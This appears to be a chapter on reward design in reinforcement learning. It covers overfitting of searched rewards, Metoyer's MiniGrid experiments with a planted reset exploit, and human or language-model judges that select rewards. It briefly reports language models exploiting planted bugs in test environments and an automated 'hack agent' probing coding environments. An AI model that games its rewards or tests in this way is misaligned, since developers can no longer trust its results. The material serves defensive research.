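A reward that compensates for one learning algorithm's weaknesses is not a problem as long as the learning setup stays fixed, because the designer needs a good policy and the reward is only a means of getting one. If the designer trains a policy, tests it and deploys it without further training, it makes no difference how the reward would have worked with A2C.

The reply fails when someone trains for longer. Extra training brings the policy closer to the behavior that is optimal under the reward, and if that behavior is to stand at the water, F will eventually fall while the return rises. Sorg's fishing agents show a related danger, because the best reward for a short life penalized catching fish, which a longer-lived agent should have done. A stronger algorithm can cause the same problem without extra training, because it gets closer to the optimum in the same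 number of steps.

Reusing a reward with another algorithm is a problem even when the reward's optimal policy is the intended one. Suppose researchers tune a reward for an algorithm with a certain component, then remove the component to measure its value. Performance may drop only because the reward was tuned with the component in place. Booth and colleagues therefore suggest defining two rewards, one to specify the task and one as a hyperparameter that helps a particular algorithm learn. In a reward search, F already specifies the task, so the selected reward is a hyperparameter, and anyone who publishes it should also publish the full learning setup.

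### A short test procedure

A designer who expects to change the setup or share the reward can test it as follows:

1. Take the two best rewards from the search and add the metric itself, with a small constant penalty if that helps.
2. Choose three setups that someone might really use, such as the original one, a different algorithm, and the original algorithm with a higher discount factor and a longer budget. Check that each can learn the task from at least one reward.
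3. Train each reward in each setup on three fresh seeds. This takes 27 runs, about a third of an 80-run search if they are all the same length. Record the final F and the average F during training separately.
4. Prefer the reward with the best average final F across the setups, unless it fails badly in one that matters. If the original winner loses here, it is overfitted to the search's setup.
5. Check the optimum. In a small world, use value iteration in every layout. Elsewhere, train the strongest available learner for several times the usual budget and look for F falling while the return rises.
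6. Write down some good, mediocre and bad episodes and compare their returns under the reward. The bad ones should include staying in a comfortable state forever. Comparing an expert with a random policy is too easy, and in one set of experiments in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* that check rejected none of about 600 rewards.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a more formal version of the last step, a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of sets of episodes matches a person's. The score can be misleading if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they really want.

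## Testing a chosen reward on a new task and a new exploit

A reward that works with every learning algorithm on the task used in the search can still fail when the task's layout changes or the environment offers the agent a shortcut. Metoyer tested a reward found by search under both conditions in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (November 2026), a single-author preprint whose tasks are all small MiniGrid worlds. Metoyer posted the search protocol and the final tests in a public repository before the first search run, so the results could not have influenced the choice of tests.

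Metoyer labels each finding by how much of its analysis was planned in advance. Registered findings come from tests whose rules were already in the protocol. Pre-specified descriptive findings are measurements Metoyer named before the data existed, but without a pass-or-fail test. All other findings are labeled exploratory.

### A reward made of four drives

The agent has four needs, each tied to an event: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and toggling a door or box. A need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts each episode at 0.5. It grows by a fixed refill rate at every step and falls by a fixed relief when its event happens. The drive combines the four needs,

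V = Σ wₖhₖ²,

where hₖ is the level of need k and wₖ is its weight, between −1 and 1. The reward for a step is the amount by which V fell, and the agent trains on this plus the task's own reward. With a weight, a relief and a refill rate for each need, a candidate reward consists of twelve numbers.

One of the searches selected a reward function in which pickups have a weight of 0.632 and a relief of 0.633. The first pickup lowers the need from 0.5 to 0 and gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.158. Later pickups give no reward because their refill rate is zero. Drops and toggles also give a reward only the first time, 0.24 and 0.10 respectively. Only the need for new views refills, over about 258 steps, and an agent that goes 100 steps without a new view loses about 0.08 in reward.

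Over an episode, these rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. If all the weights are positive, the drive, V, can't fall below zero, so no behaviour can earn more than the starting drive, which is 0.64 for this reward. This cap rules out the reward flooding that Wang and colleagues found.

### Two searches and six finalists

The search used DoorKey-8×8 and UnlockPickup as training tasks. In UnlockPickup, the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box. F was the success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learning raised it. Each candidate had three training runs on each task.

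One search used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a standard optimiser for numerical parameters. It draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best of them and stretches it in the directions that have produced better candidates. Metoyer ran 12 batches of 10. The other search drew 120 candidates at random from the same space. Evaluating the 240 candidates took 1,440 training runs. Retraining the three best from each search on ten fresh seeds per task took another 120, for a total of 1,560.

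| Finalist | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, no. 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES, no. 113 (selected) | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES, no. 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random, no. 57 (selected) | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random, no. 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random, no. 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

Every CMA-ES finalist had a higher search score than every random-search finalist, but the order reversed on fresh seeds. The scores are pre-specified descriptive findings, while Metoyer's interpretation of the drops in score as a winner's curse is exploratory.

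The size of the falls fits that explanation. A search score has a standard error of roughly 0.06, judging by how much the selected CMA-ES reward's score later varied between seeds. CMA-ES concentrates its later batches around earlier high-scoring candidates, so many of its candidates were probably about equally good, and the best of 40 equally good candidates would score about 0.12 too high by chance. Random candidates differ much more in quality, so luck accounts for less of the best one's lead.

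But a winner's curse can't explain why the random finalists rose. The two smaller rises are within ordinary noise. All three random finalists also shared the same ten seeds per task in the retest, so a favourable set would have raised them together. The CMA-ES finalists used a different set. Metoyer names this difference in seeds as a competing explanation but did not test it. Retraining all six finalists on the same seeds would have removed that difference.

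The table is weak evidence about which search method is better, since Metoyer ran each one only once. An exploratory analysis suggests why random sampling did about as well as the other methods. Candidates scored higher on average if they had positive weights on pickups and toggles, and if those two needs didn't refill. A random draw gets each of these four choices right half the time, so about one draw in 16, or seven or eight in 120, gets all four right.

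### The held-out task

Metoyer chose the held-out task by a rule fixed in advance. To exclude tasks that were too hard or too easy, the rule required the better of two baselines, training on the task reward alone or with a novelty bonus, to score between 0.05 and 0.85. KeyCorridorS3R2 qualified with 0.053 and DoorKey-16×16 failed with 0.045, so the evidence about transfer comes from one task. With five seeds per baseline, the difference between those two scores could easily be chance.

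In the *Key Corridor* task, according to its MiniGrid page, the agent has to pick up an object behind a locked door, and the key is hidden in another room. Several doors are closed, whereas the obstacle in the training tasks is a single locked door.

The final evaluation trained 20 agents for each combination of reward and task. It included the satiation reward from Metoyer's previous paper, a hand-designed reward of the same kind with needs for exploring, grasping and opening. For KeyCorridor, Metoyer had tied the grasping and opening needs to the events that matter there, picking up a key and opening the locked door. The table below shows average success over training, and its last column counts the agents whose success rate averaged at least 90% at the end.

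| Reward | DoorKey-8×8 | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridorS3R2 (held out) | Solved held-out task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| With novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| With random-search reward | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| With CMA-ES reward | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| With satiation reward | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

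The CMA-ES reward beat the task reward alone, the novelty bonus and the random-search reward on the held-out task, which played no part in selecting it. All three results are registered findings, and each gap passed the protocol's minimum of 0.05.

It did not help enough to solve the task reliably. Four of 20 against none of 20 is also weak evidence by itself (p = 0.053, exploratory), and all 20 succeeded with the satiation reward. The comparison with the satiation reward is descriptive, and it indicates how much an hour of thought about the task might help compared with a search over generic events. Metoyer's untested explanation is that the CMA-ES reward gives credit for opening the first door of any kind. The agent may use up that credit on the door to the key's room, and then it gets none for opening the locked door. The satiation reward gives credit only for the locked door, and its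 need keeps growing until that door opens. On UnlockPickup, where the satiation reward also used generic events, it did much worse than the CMA-ES reward.

The CMA-ES reward also transferred better to the held-out task than the random-search reward, although the training tasks had not shown a clear difference between the two. Metoyer had registered a prediction that the CMA-ES reward would beat the random-search reward on both training tasks, but neither test confirmed this. A designer choosing between them by fresh-seed score would have kept the random-search reward, which scored 0.632 against 0.596. The CMA-ES reward may have transferred better because its formula gives 0.158 for picking something up, while the random-search formula gives about 0.01. That difference may matter more when the key is in another room.

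The weights in a selected reward can also mislead. The CMA-ES reward gives its largest weight to dropping an object, but this may be an accident of where CMA-ES happened to concentrate its search. The weight has a plausible explanation, since an agent carrying a key has to put it down before it can pick up a box. However, the random-search reward slightly penalises drops and did nearly as well on UnlockPickup. Among the random candidates, those with a positive weight on drops also scored lower on average than those with a negative one (0.105 against 0.171, exploratory).

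Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) aimed for wider transfer in *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*. They searched over mechanisms that adapt an agent's reward as it learns. According to Metoyer's summary, two of the resulting programs matched or beat published curiosity methods in very different domains.

### A shortcut that the search never saw

MiniGrid has an action called "done" that does nothing in these tasks. For the exploit test, Metoyer made it set all four needs to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode then gives the agent the whole starting drive of 0.64 as reward at once, without a key or a door. Because that reward is positive, the protocol's prediction was that learning would collapse.

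On DoorKey-8×8, average success over training was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it, a registered finding. All 20 agents solved the task without the reset, but only 4 of 20 did with it. The score with the reset was also below the 0.286 for the task reward alone, but that comparison is only descriptive because it used different seeds and the scores for the task reward alone varied widely.

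Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random, so they were not simply standing still and pressing it. At the end of training, the entropy of their policies, which measures how unpredictable their choices were, averaged 1.52 nats, compared with 0.39 for agents without the reset and 1.95 for random choice. Metoyer's pre-specified label for wireheading, meaning tampering with one's own reward signal, required more than one press per episode. Metoyer concedes that any policy that wanders for hundreds of steps will pass that threshold.

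Part of the collapse follows from the formula. A reset also empties the needs for pickups and toggles, which never refill, so after one press the key and the door yield no reward for the rest of the episode. An untrained agent that presses on one step in seven has only about a one-in-five chance of avoiding a press in its first ten steps, so it rarely learns anything about keys from the drives. This explains why the reward's benefit is lost, but not why the agent does worse than with the task reward alone.

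The collapse happened even though the reward's best policy still solves the task. An agent that presses once and then reaches the goal within 26 steps earns about 1.6, while an agent that never reaches the goal earns at most 0.64. Working out the optimal policy, as Booth and colleagues did for Hungry-Thirsty, would therefore have missed the fault, which appeared only in training with the reset available.

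*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) had already tested the same reset on the satiation reward, so the result was not a surprise. Agents solved DoorKey-8×8 on 2 of 80 seeds with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In each of the 200 layouts sampled per task, at least one policy that solved the task earned more than every policy that didn't. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that frequent rewards for pressing drown out the goal reward, which a near-random agent rarely reaches.

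### Adding the exploit to the search

Selection could not have protected the reward against this exploit, because the reset did nothing during the search. For example, if a candidate's need for drops has zero relief and zero refill, that need stays at 0.5 whatever the agent does. Its weight then has no effect on training, so weights of 1 and −1 give the same F, apart from noise. Once a reset is available, a weight of 1 adds 0.25 to the reward for the first press and a weight of −1 subtracts 0.25, so the candidate with the weight of −1 is safer.

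Selection may even have made the problem worse, because positive weights on pickups and toggles were associated with higher fitness, and these weights also let an agent gain reward from a reset.

Metoyer recommends including the exploits a designer can anticipate in the environments used for selection. If the search had included the reset, the CMA-ES reward would have scored about 0.14 on DoorKey-8×8 and probably lost to another candidate. The search space includes twelve-number rewards with all weights at zero, which are equivalent to training on the task reward alone, so a thorough search should do at least that well. It might also find a candidate with a negative weight on a need that nothing relieves, which would penalize the agent for its first press. Nobody has tested whether agents learn well from such a reward.

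The alternative is to change the environment. In Metoyer's earlier experiments, a penalty of 0.1 for each press restored the task on all 20 seeds, though learning was slower than without the reset. A penalty of 0.01 restored it on only three. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too small, so the right penalty is hard to guess and worth measuring.

One drawback of including an exploit in the search is that it protects only against exploits that someone has thought of or found. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an automated way of finding exploits while training a language model, in which a "hack agent" probed coding environments for leaks and weaknesses. The developers repaired what it found and ran it again until it could find no successful exploit. That is a sensible stopping rule, but the repairs cover only exploits that this agent could find.

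Protection against one exploit may not extend to another, either. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of exploit in text games and recorded which ones language models used. GPT-5.4-mini never read a hidden file containing the solution, but it exploited a planted bug in 40% of its trials. The study tested already trained language models rather than agents trained on a candidate reward, but a reward that works when the agent has a reset button could similarly fail when the agent can fool the event detector.

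The third drawback depends on which score the exploit raises. Pressing reset raises the agent's reward but lowers F, so selection works against rewards that encourage it. Other exploits raise F itself, for example by making the environment report success when the goal is out of reach. If the search includes such an exploit, selection will favour rewards that lead agents to use it, so the designer has to detect each use and count it as a failure.

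### A checklist for a selected reward

These tests cost little compared with the search. Metoyer's final evaluation and exploit test took 340 training runs and about $5 of computing, while the search and the retraining of finalists took 1,560 runs and about $22. Before the search starts, the designer should write down the tests and the results that would count as failure.

1. **Fresh seeds.** Freeze the reward and retrain on seeds that no candidate has used, with the same seeds for every finalist. Ten runs are a reasonable number. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten to check that an evolved reward schedule is not a lucky result, and scores them on the task reward alone.
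2. **A held-out task.** Choose at least one task, preferably several, that differs in structure from the training tasks, such as one with several doors instead of one. Check first that the baselines neither fail completely nor succeed easily. Include a reward that someone has written for the task by hand, since a searched reward can beat every generic baseline and still be a poor choice.
3. **A planted exploit of the reward.** Add a cheap action that pays the agent without advancing the task, and train with and without it. Compare F between the two conditions, and compare the rate of use per step with that of a random policy. Keep at least one exploit out of the search for this purpose.
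4. **A planted exploit of the metric.** Write a policy by hand that does the task wrongly and score it on F, which takes no training at all. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, scripted humanoids that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place scored about as well on the benchmark's walking and crawling rewards as high-scoring trained policies.

The reward must stay fixed when it is tested on the held-out task. Running a new search on that task tests the search procedure instead, as when *RF-Agent* generated new rewards for making the four-legged Ant lie on its back. *A Bird's-Eye View* tuned a search recipe on four tasks, and the recipe still ranked above its parent method with those tasks excluded. This supports reusing the recipe, but each reward it produces still needs its own tests. Metoyer's results are similarly limited because they cover one selected reward per search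 method and one PPO configuration, and only the CMA-ES reward was tested on the exploit.

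## Selecting by human or model judgement when there is no metric

So far, F has been a formula, but some tasks, such as racing with good sportsmanship, are hard to score with one. Eureka uses F to pick the winner of each round and to give the language model feedback on what to improve. Without a metric, something else has to pick the winner, give the feedback or do both.

### Comments from a person

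In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), each round produces only one reward, so a person gives feedback on it rather than choosing among several. GPT-4 receives a one-sentence goal and an outline of the environment, written by an expert as Python classes. It writes code for a dense reward function and fixes the code if it crashes. PPO or SAC then trains a policy on the reward. A person watches a video of the policy and comments in everyday language, and GPT-4 uses the comments to revise the code.

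Unlike Eureka's, this procedure has no automatic metric and no competing candidates, so it is closer to ordinary trial and error with a language model doing the programming. Each comment also requires a training run first, which took between half an hour and ten hours.

Xie and colleagues tested it on 17 robot-arm tasks from two benchmarks that include expert-written rewards. On 13 of them, GPT-4's rewards led to success rates and learning speeds similar to or better than the expert rewards did, even though the training settings were tuned for the expert rewards. These were GPT-4's first attempts, written before anyone had commented, so the results are not evidence about the value of feedback. For opening a cabinet door, one of its rewards beat the expert's partly because it left out the last stage, steadying the door, and so made the task easier to learn.

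The evidence on feedback comes from two tasks. In one, a robot arm has to stack one cube on another and let go. GPT-4's first rewards didn't solve this reliably. When GPT-4 had been given an expert's reward for a similar task as an example, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. Rewards written without an example improved much less, so comments may not be enough to fix a poor first reward.

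In the other task, the four-legged Ant had to lie down but did so the wrong way up. A comment about which way its torso should face fixed this. The original instruction didn't specify a direction, so the first policy would have satisfied a metric that matched the instruction exactly.

The researchers wrote the comments themselves, based on the video and the learning curve but without looking at the code. They also judged whether six new behaviours, such as a back flip, had succeeded, and reported success rates of 94% to 100% over 100 episodes each. No outside viewers checked these judgements.

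### People as the fitness metric

People can also choose among several rewards by comparing the trained policies in pairs. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) did this for a simulated car, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. Evaluators watch 30- to 40-second clips from two policies and pick the better one or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for what was satisfactory and what needs work.

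REvolve turns these choices into fitness scores with the Elo system used in chess. A policy gains rating points when it wins, and gains more if its opponent had a higher rating. REvolve uses the scores to select which rewards GPT-4 changes or combines next, with the ticked boxes as guidance for GPT-4. It keeps several groups of rewards, and a new reward enters its group only if its score is at least the group's average.

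Hazra and colleagues report that agents trained on these rewards outperformed agents from other leading methods. The search selects for agreement with people, but only with those who voted, and only about what the clips showed. If a car crashes once in every half hour of driving, a 40-second clip has about a 2% chance of including a crash. A fairer check would show longer recordings to people who had not voted during the search.

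The work also grows quickly with the number of candidates. Comparing every pair among 16 policies takes 120 comparisons, or 600 over five rounds. At 80 seconds per pair, that is more than 13 hours of watching. An Elo rating doesn't need every pair, but it is less reliable with fewer comparisons. *CoRe* (2026) also uses preference labels to search among rewards that a language model has refined.

### A language model that compares drivers

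Ma, Subramanian and colleagues used a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to make the comparisons for Gran Turismo 7. They asked a person for only one comment per round. In the task description, the goal is a driver that wins races, obeys the rules and is a good sport.

In each round, GPT-4o writes ten rewards, each a weighted sum of several components. A filter keeps five, and a variant of SAC trains a driver on each for 300 epochs, a fifth of full training. A full run takes about ten days on one A100 GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so each shorter run takes about two days. The filter avoids spending that time on rewards that conflict with earlier judgements.

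**The filter.** Suppose the system has stored N earlier comparisons between recorded drives. A candidate reward agrees with a comparison if it gives the preferred drive a higher average reward per step. If it agrees with P of them, its alignment coefficient is

σ = (2P − N) / N.

Like Kendall's rank correlation, it runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

For example, suppose the judge preferred drive A to drive C, and preferred both to drive B because its driver pushed other cars aside. A reward for progress alone might average 0.5 on A, 0.7 on B and 0.4 on C. It matches the judge only in ranking A above C, so σ = (2 − 3) / 3 = −0.33. With a penalty for contact, the averages might be 0.4 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.3 on C. That reward matches all three comparisons and has a σ of 1, so the filter would select it over the first.

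The judge, GPT-4.1, compares all ten pairs of the five trained drivers. For each pair, it receives up to the first three minutes of driving, split into 15-second clips, along with the game's data about the cars. It describes what both drivers do in each clip. A language model then reads all the descriptions and picks the better driver, with no ties allowed.

**The ranking.** A Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into a ranking. It gives each driver i a positive strength bᵢ and assumes that

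probability that i beats j = bᵢ / (bᵢ + bⱼ).

A driver with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Fitting the model finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most likely. When every pair meets once, as here, the model ranks drivers by their number of wins. It is more useful when some pairs never meet or others meet several times.

A person (one of the researchers in these experiments) watches the top-ranked driver and comments on it. The next prompt contains the comment, the winning reward and the values of that reward's components during training. After four rounds, the selected reward is used in three full training runs.

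### Results against GT Sophy

The benchmark was GT Sophy, an agent that has beaten top human players, with a reward that experts refined over time. Each driver started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in opponents. As a proxy for sportsmanship, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues measured the time spent touching other cars and the time spent off the course. They added the second measure after seeing some drivers take illegal shortcuts. If a driver exceeded the worst value from five GT Sophy training runs on either measure, the team counted it as finishing last. This test favours GT Sophy, which can't fail it because its own runs set the limits.

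They ran the full system ten times and compared it with two simpler versions. The first, much like Text2Reward, generates a single reward per round and trains a policy on it, with human comments but no filter or judge. The second keeps the filter and judge but replaces the person's comments with a language model's description of the winning driver.

| Result over ten searches | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
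|---|---|---|---|
| Final driver stayed within the limits | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Final driver placed better than GT Sophy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Best driver's distance to the leading car (metres) | 243 | 269 | 320 |

GT Sophy averaged 318 metres on the last measure, and a human expert averaged 549. Each figure for the searches is the best of ten, so it overstates what one search is likely to achieve. All ten searches with the full system produced an acceptable driver, but seven of those drivers did not beat GT Sophy.

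Human comments had the clearest effect. A difference as large as 10 against 3 would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.003 by Fisher's exact test), while the differences between the first two columns could easily be chance. Without human comments, the rewards also tended to get worse over the rounds, even though the judge still chose the winning drivers.

Much of the spread between searches may come from the weights on the reward terms. All 200 rewards that the full system generated had terms for progress, collisions and staying on the track. When Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tuned the weights to match the best search's reward, the average correlation with that reward was nearly 1. They retrained drivers on two poor rewards that had been tuned this way. One driver improved, and the other placed better but collided more, so a close match between reward values did not guarantee the same behaviour.

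The system also trained drivers to race in reverse and to drift as much as possible. Human viewers judged that one search was enough for each task, but there was no standard for how good the drivers could have been.

### How often the judge agrees with people

To check the judge, ten people who knew the game compared pairs of drivers from ten randomly chosen rounds, without knowing what the judge had chosen. At least two people labelled each pair.

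| Source of the judgement | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| Judge with video and game data | 74.1% |
| Judge with game data only | 71.5% |
| Judge with video only | 63.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the full judge closes about 85% of the gap between guessing and human agreement. With video alone, it closes less than half. People judged from video alone, whereas much of GPT-4.1's success depends on numbers available from a game but not from a camera. GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may interpret video better.

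An average over all pairs doesn't show how well the judge separates the best drivers, which is what selection requires. The judge can also miss anything that happens after the first three minutes. A driver that races cleanly on the first lap but forces cars off the track on the last lap would get a good verdict.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues reason that if the judge were no better than chance, the system would amount to generating one reward per round. The single-reward version is therefore the closest to an experiment that removes the judge's preferences, but it also removes the filter. It produced 8 acceptable drivers out of 10, so the benefit of the judge remains uncertain.

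The filter probably contributed little, because it had no comparisons in the first round and only 30 by the fourth. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues pooled 400 comparisons from all ten searches and found that the alignment coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict, comfortably better than chance, which of two rewards would train the preferred driver. Even this result may be optimistic, because they tested the coefficient partly on the same comparisons they had used to calculate it. A designer could collect 105 comparisons in one round by training 15 drivers, but that would use up the training time that the filter is meant to save.

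### Metrics written by a language model

In LEARN-Opt, the system by Cardenoso and Caarls, a language model writes the metrics. After the first batch of policies has run, the model proposes a measurement, writes code to calculate it and writes a second function to rank the candidates. It does this three times, producing three "analysers". In every round, each analyser selects one candidate, and a majority vote decides the winner. The winner's code and measurements then go into the next prompt.

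The vote protects against one analyser choosing an odd metric. If each analyser is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of the three are right 78% of the time. But all three come from the same language model and the same description. If the description leaves something out, all three may leave it out too, and voting can't correct that.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten searches per method on five tasks, with 40 candidates in each search. They also tested LEARN-Opt with a hand-written metric in place of its own, which isolates how much performance is lost without a hand-written metric. The table gives the average over the ten searches after they retrained policies on four new seeds.

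| Task | Default reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with hand-written metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Hovering: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ant: speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Drawer: share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

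The hand-written metric clearly helped on hovering and Ant, but made little difference on the humanoid and the drawer. In every row, the simulator's default reward did better than the reward from a typical search with any of these methods.

LEARN-Opt's favourable results come from the best of its ten searches, where it beat the default reward on four of the five tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best search with their own hand-written metrics, which a designer without a metric couldn't do. Watching the ten final policies would be a practical alternative, but it would bring a person back into the process.

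Their check of the analysers has a similar limit. Across 150 sets of candidates, they recorded how often the analysers' vote picked the same winner as the hand-written metric. Agreement rose as analysers were added, up to three, and fell when each analyser used more metrics. No people judged the policies, and all the tasks have an obvious measure, such as forward speed. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a language model could write a metric for sportsmanship.

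### Distance from an expert

If someone can demonstrate the right behaviour, the search can select policies by how closely they match the demonstration. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) measured this match with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that points in one set have to move to match another set. If an agent visits positions 1, 2 and 3 and the expert visits 2, 3 and 4, the distance is 1. In the experiments, each point was a state and the action taken there.

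The rewards in this search also come from imitation. A neural network called the discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. For each state-action pair, its output ℓ estimates the logarithm of the ratio of the pair's frequency in the expert's behaviour to its frequency in the agent's. A formula then turns ℓ into a reward. GAIL, a well-known method from 2016, uses ln(1 + e^ℓ).

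GPT-4.1-mini combined existing formulas into 200 candidates, and the search selected those whose agents came closest to the expert in a simplified Space Invaders. This took three hours. The winner was

0.5 × sigmoid(ℓ) × (tanh(ℓ) + 1), where sigmoid(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^−ℓ).

At ℓ = −2, a value that Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random play, GAIL gives a reward of 0.13 and the new formula gives 0.002. At ℓ = 0, the rewards are 0.69 and 0.25. The new formula gives almost no reward for very poor behaviour, and its reward never exceeds 1. The researchers think both properties make training more stable.

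Compared with GAIL, the new formula reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the game score, on a scale from random play to the expert, by 12.5%. Selection did not use the game score. The formula also did better than GAIL when policies were trained with A2C instead of PPO. It did better than earlier formulas on most of the other tasks, but an older formula was better on Reacher, a simulated arm.

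PPO trained the expert policies on each task's own reward, and no people judged the results, so the agreement is between imitation distance and a known score. This is encouraging, but a human demonstrator may have faults that no score measures. A search for the closest match will favour rewards that reproduce those faults, and it will also count an improvement on the expert as an error.

A policy can also have a small average distance from the expert and still make a serious mistake. Suppose two cars each drive for 1,000 steps. The first stays 10 centimetres to the side of the expert's line throughout, while the second follows the line exactly except for ten steps, when it swerves 2 metres and hits someone. If the distance compares only the cars' positions with the expert's at each step, the average is 0.1 metres for the first car and 0.02 metres for the second. The search would keep the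 reward that trained the second car unless the designer added a separate check for collisions.

### Checking a substitute before relying on it

Retraining on new seeds won't expose errors like these, just as it won't expose a faulty metric. The designer can instead ask people to compare about 100 pairs of policies and count how often the substitute agrees with them. At 75% agreement, the margin of error is about 8 points. Two people should label each pair, because how often they agree shows how clear the task is.

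The sample should include comparisons between good policies of similar quality, and some full-length episodes if the judge sees only excerpts. Repeating the check with policies from the last round is also worthwhile, because selection may have made the judge's mistakes more common among them.
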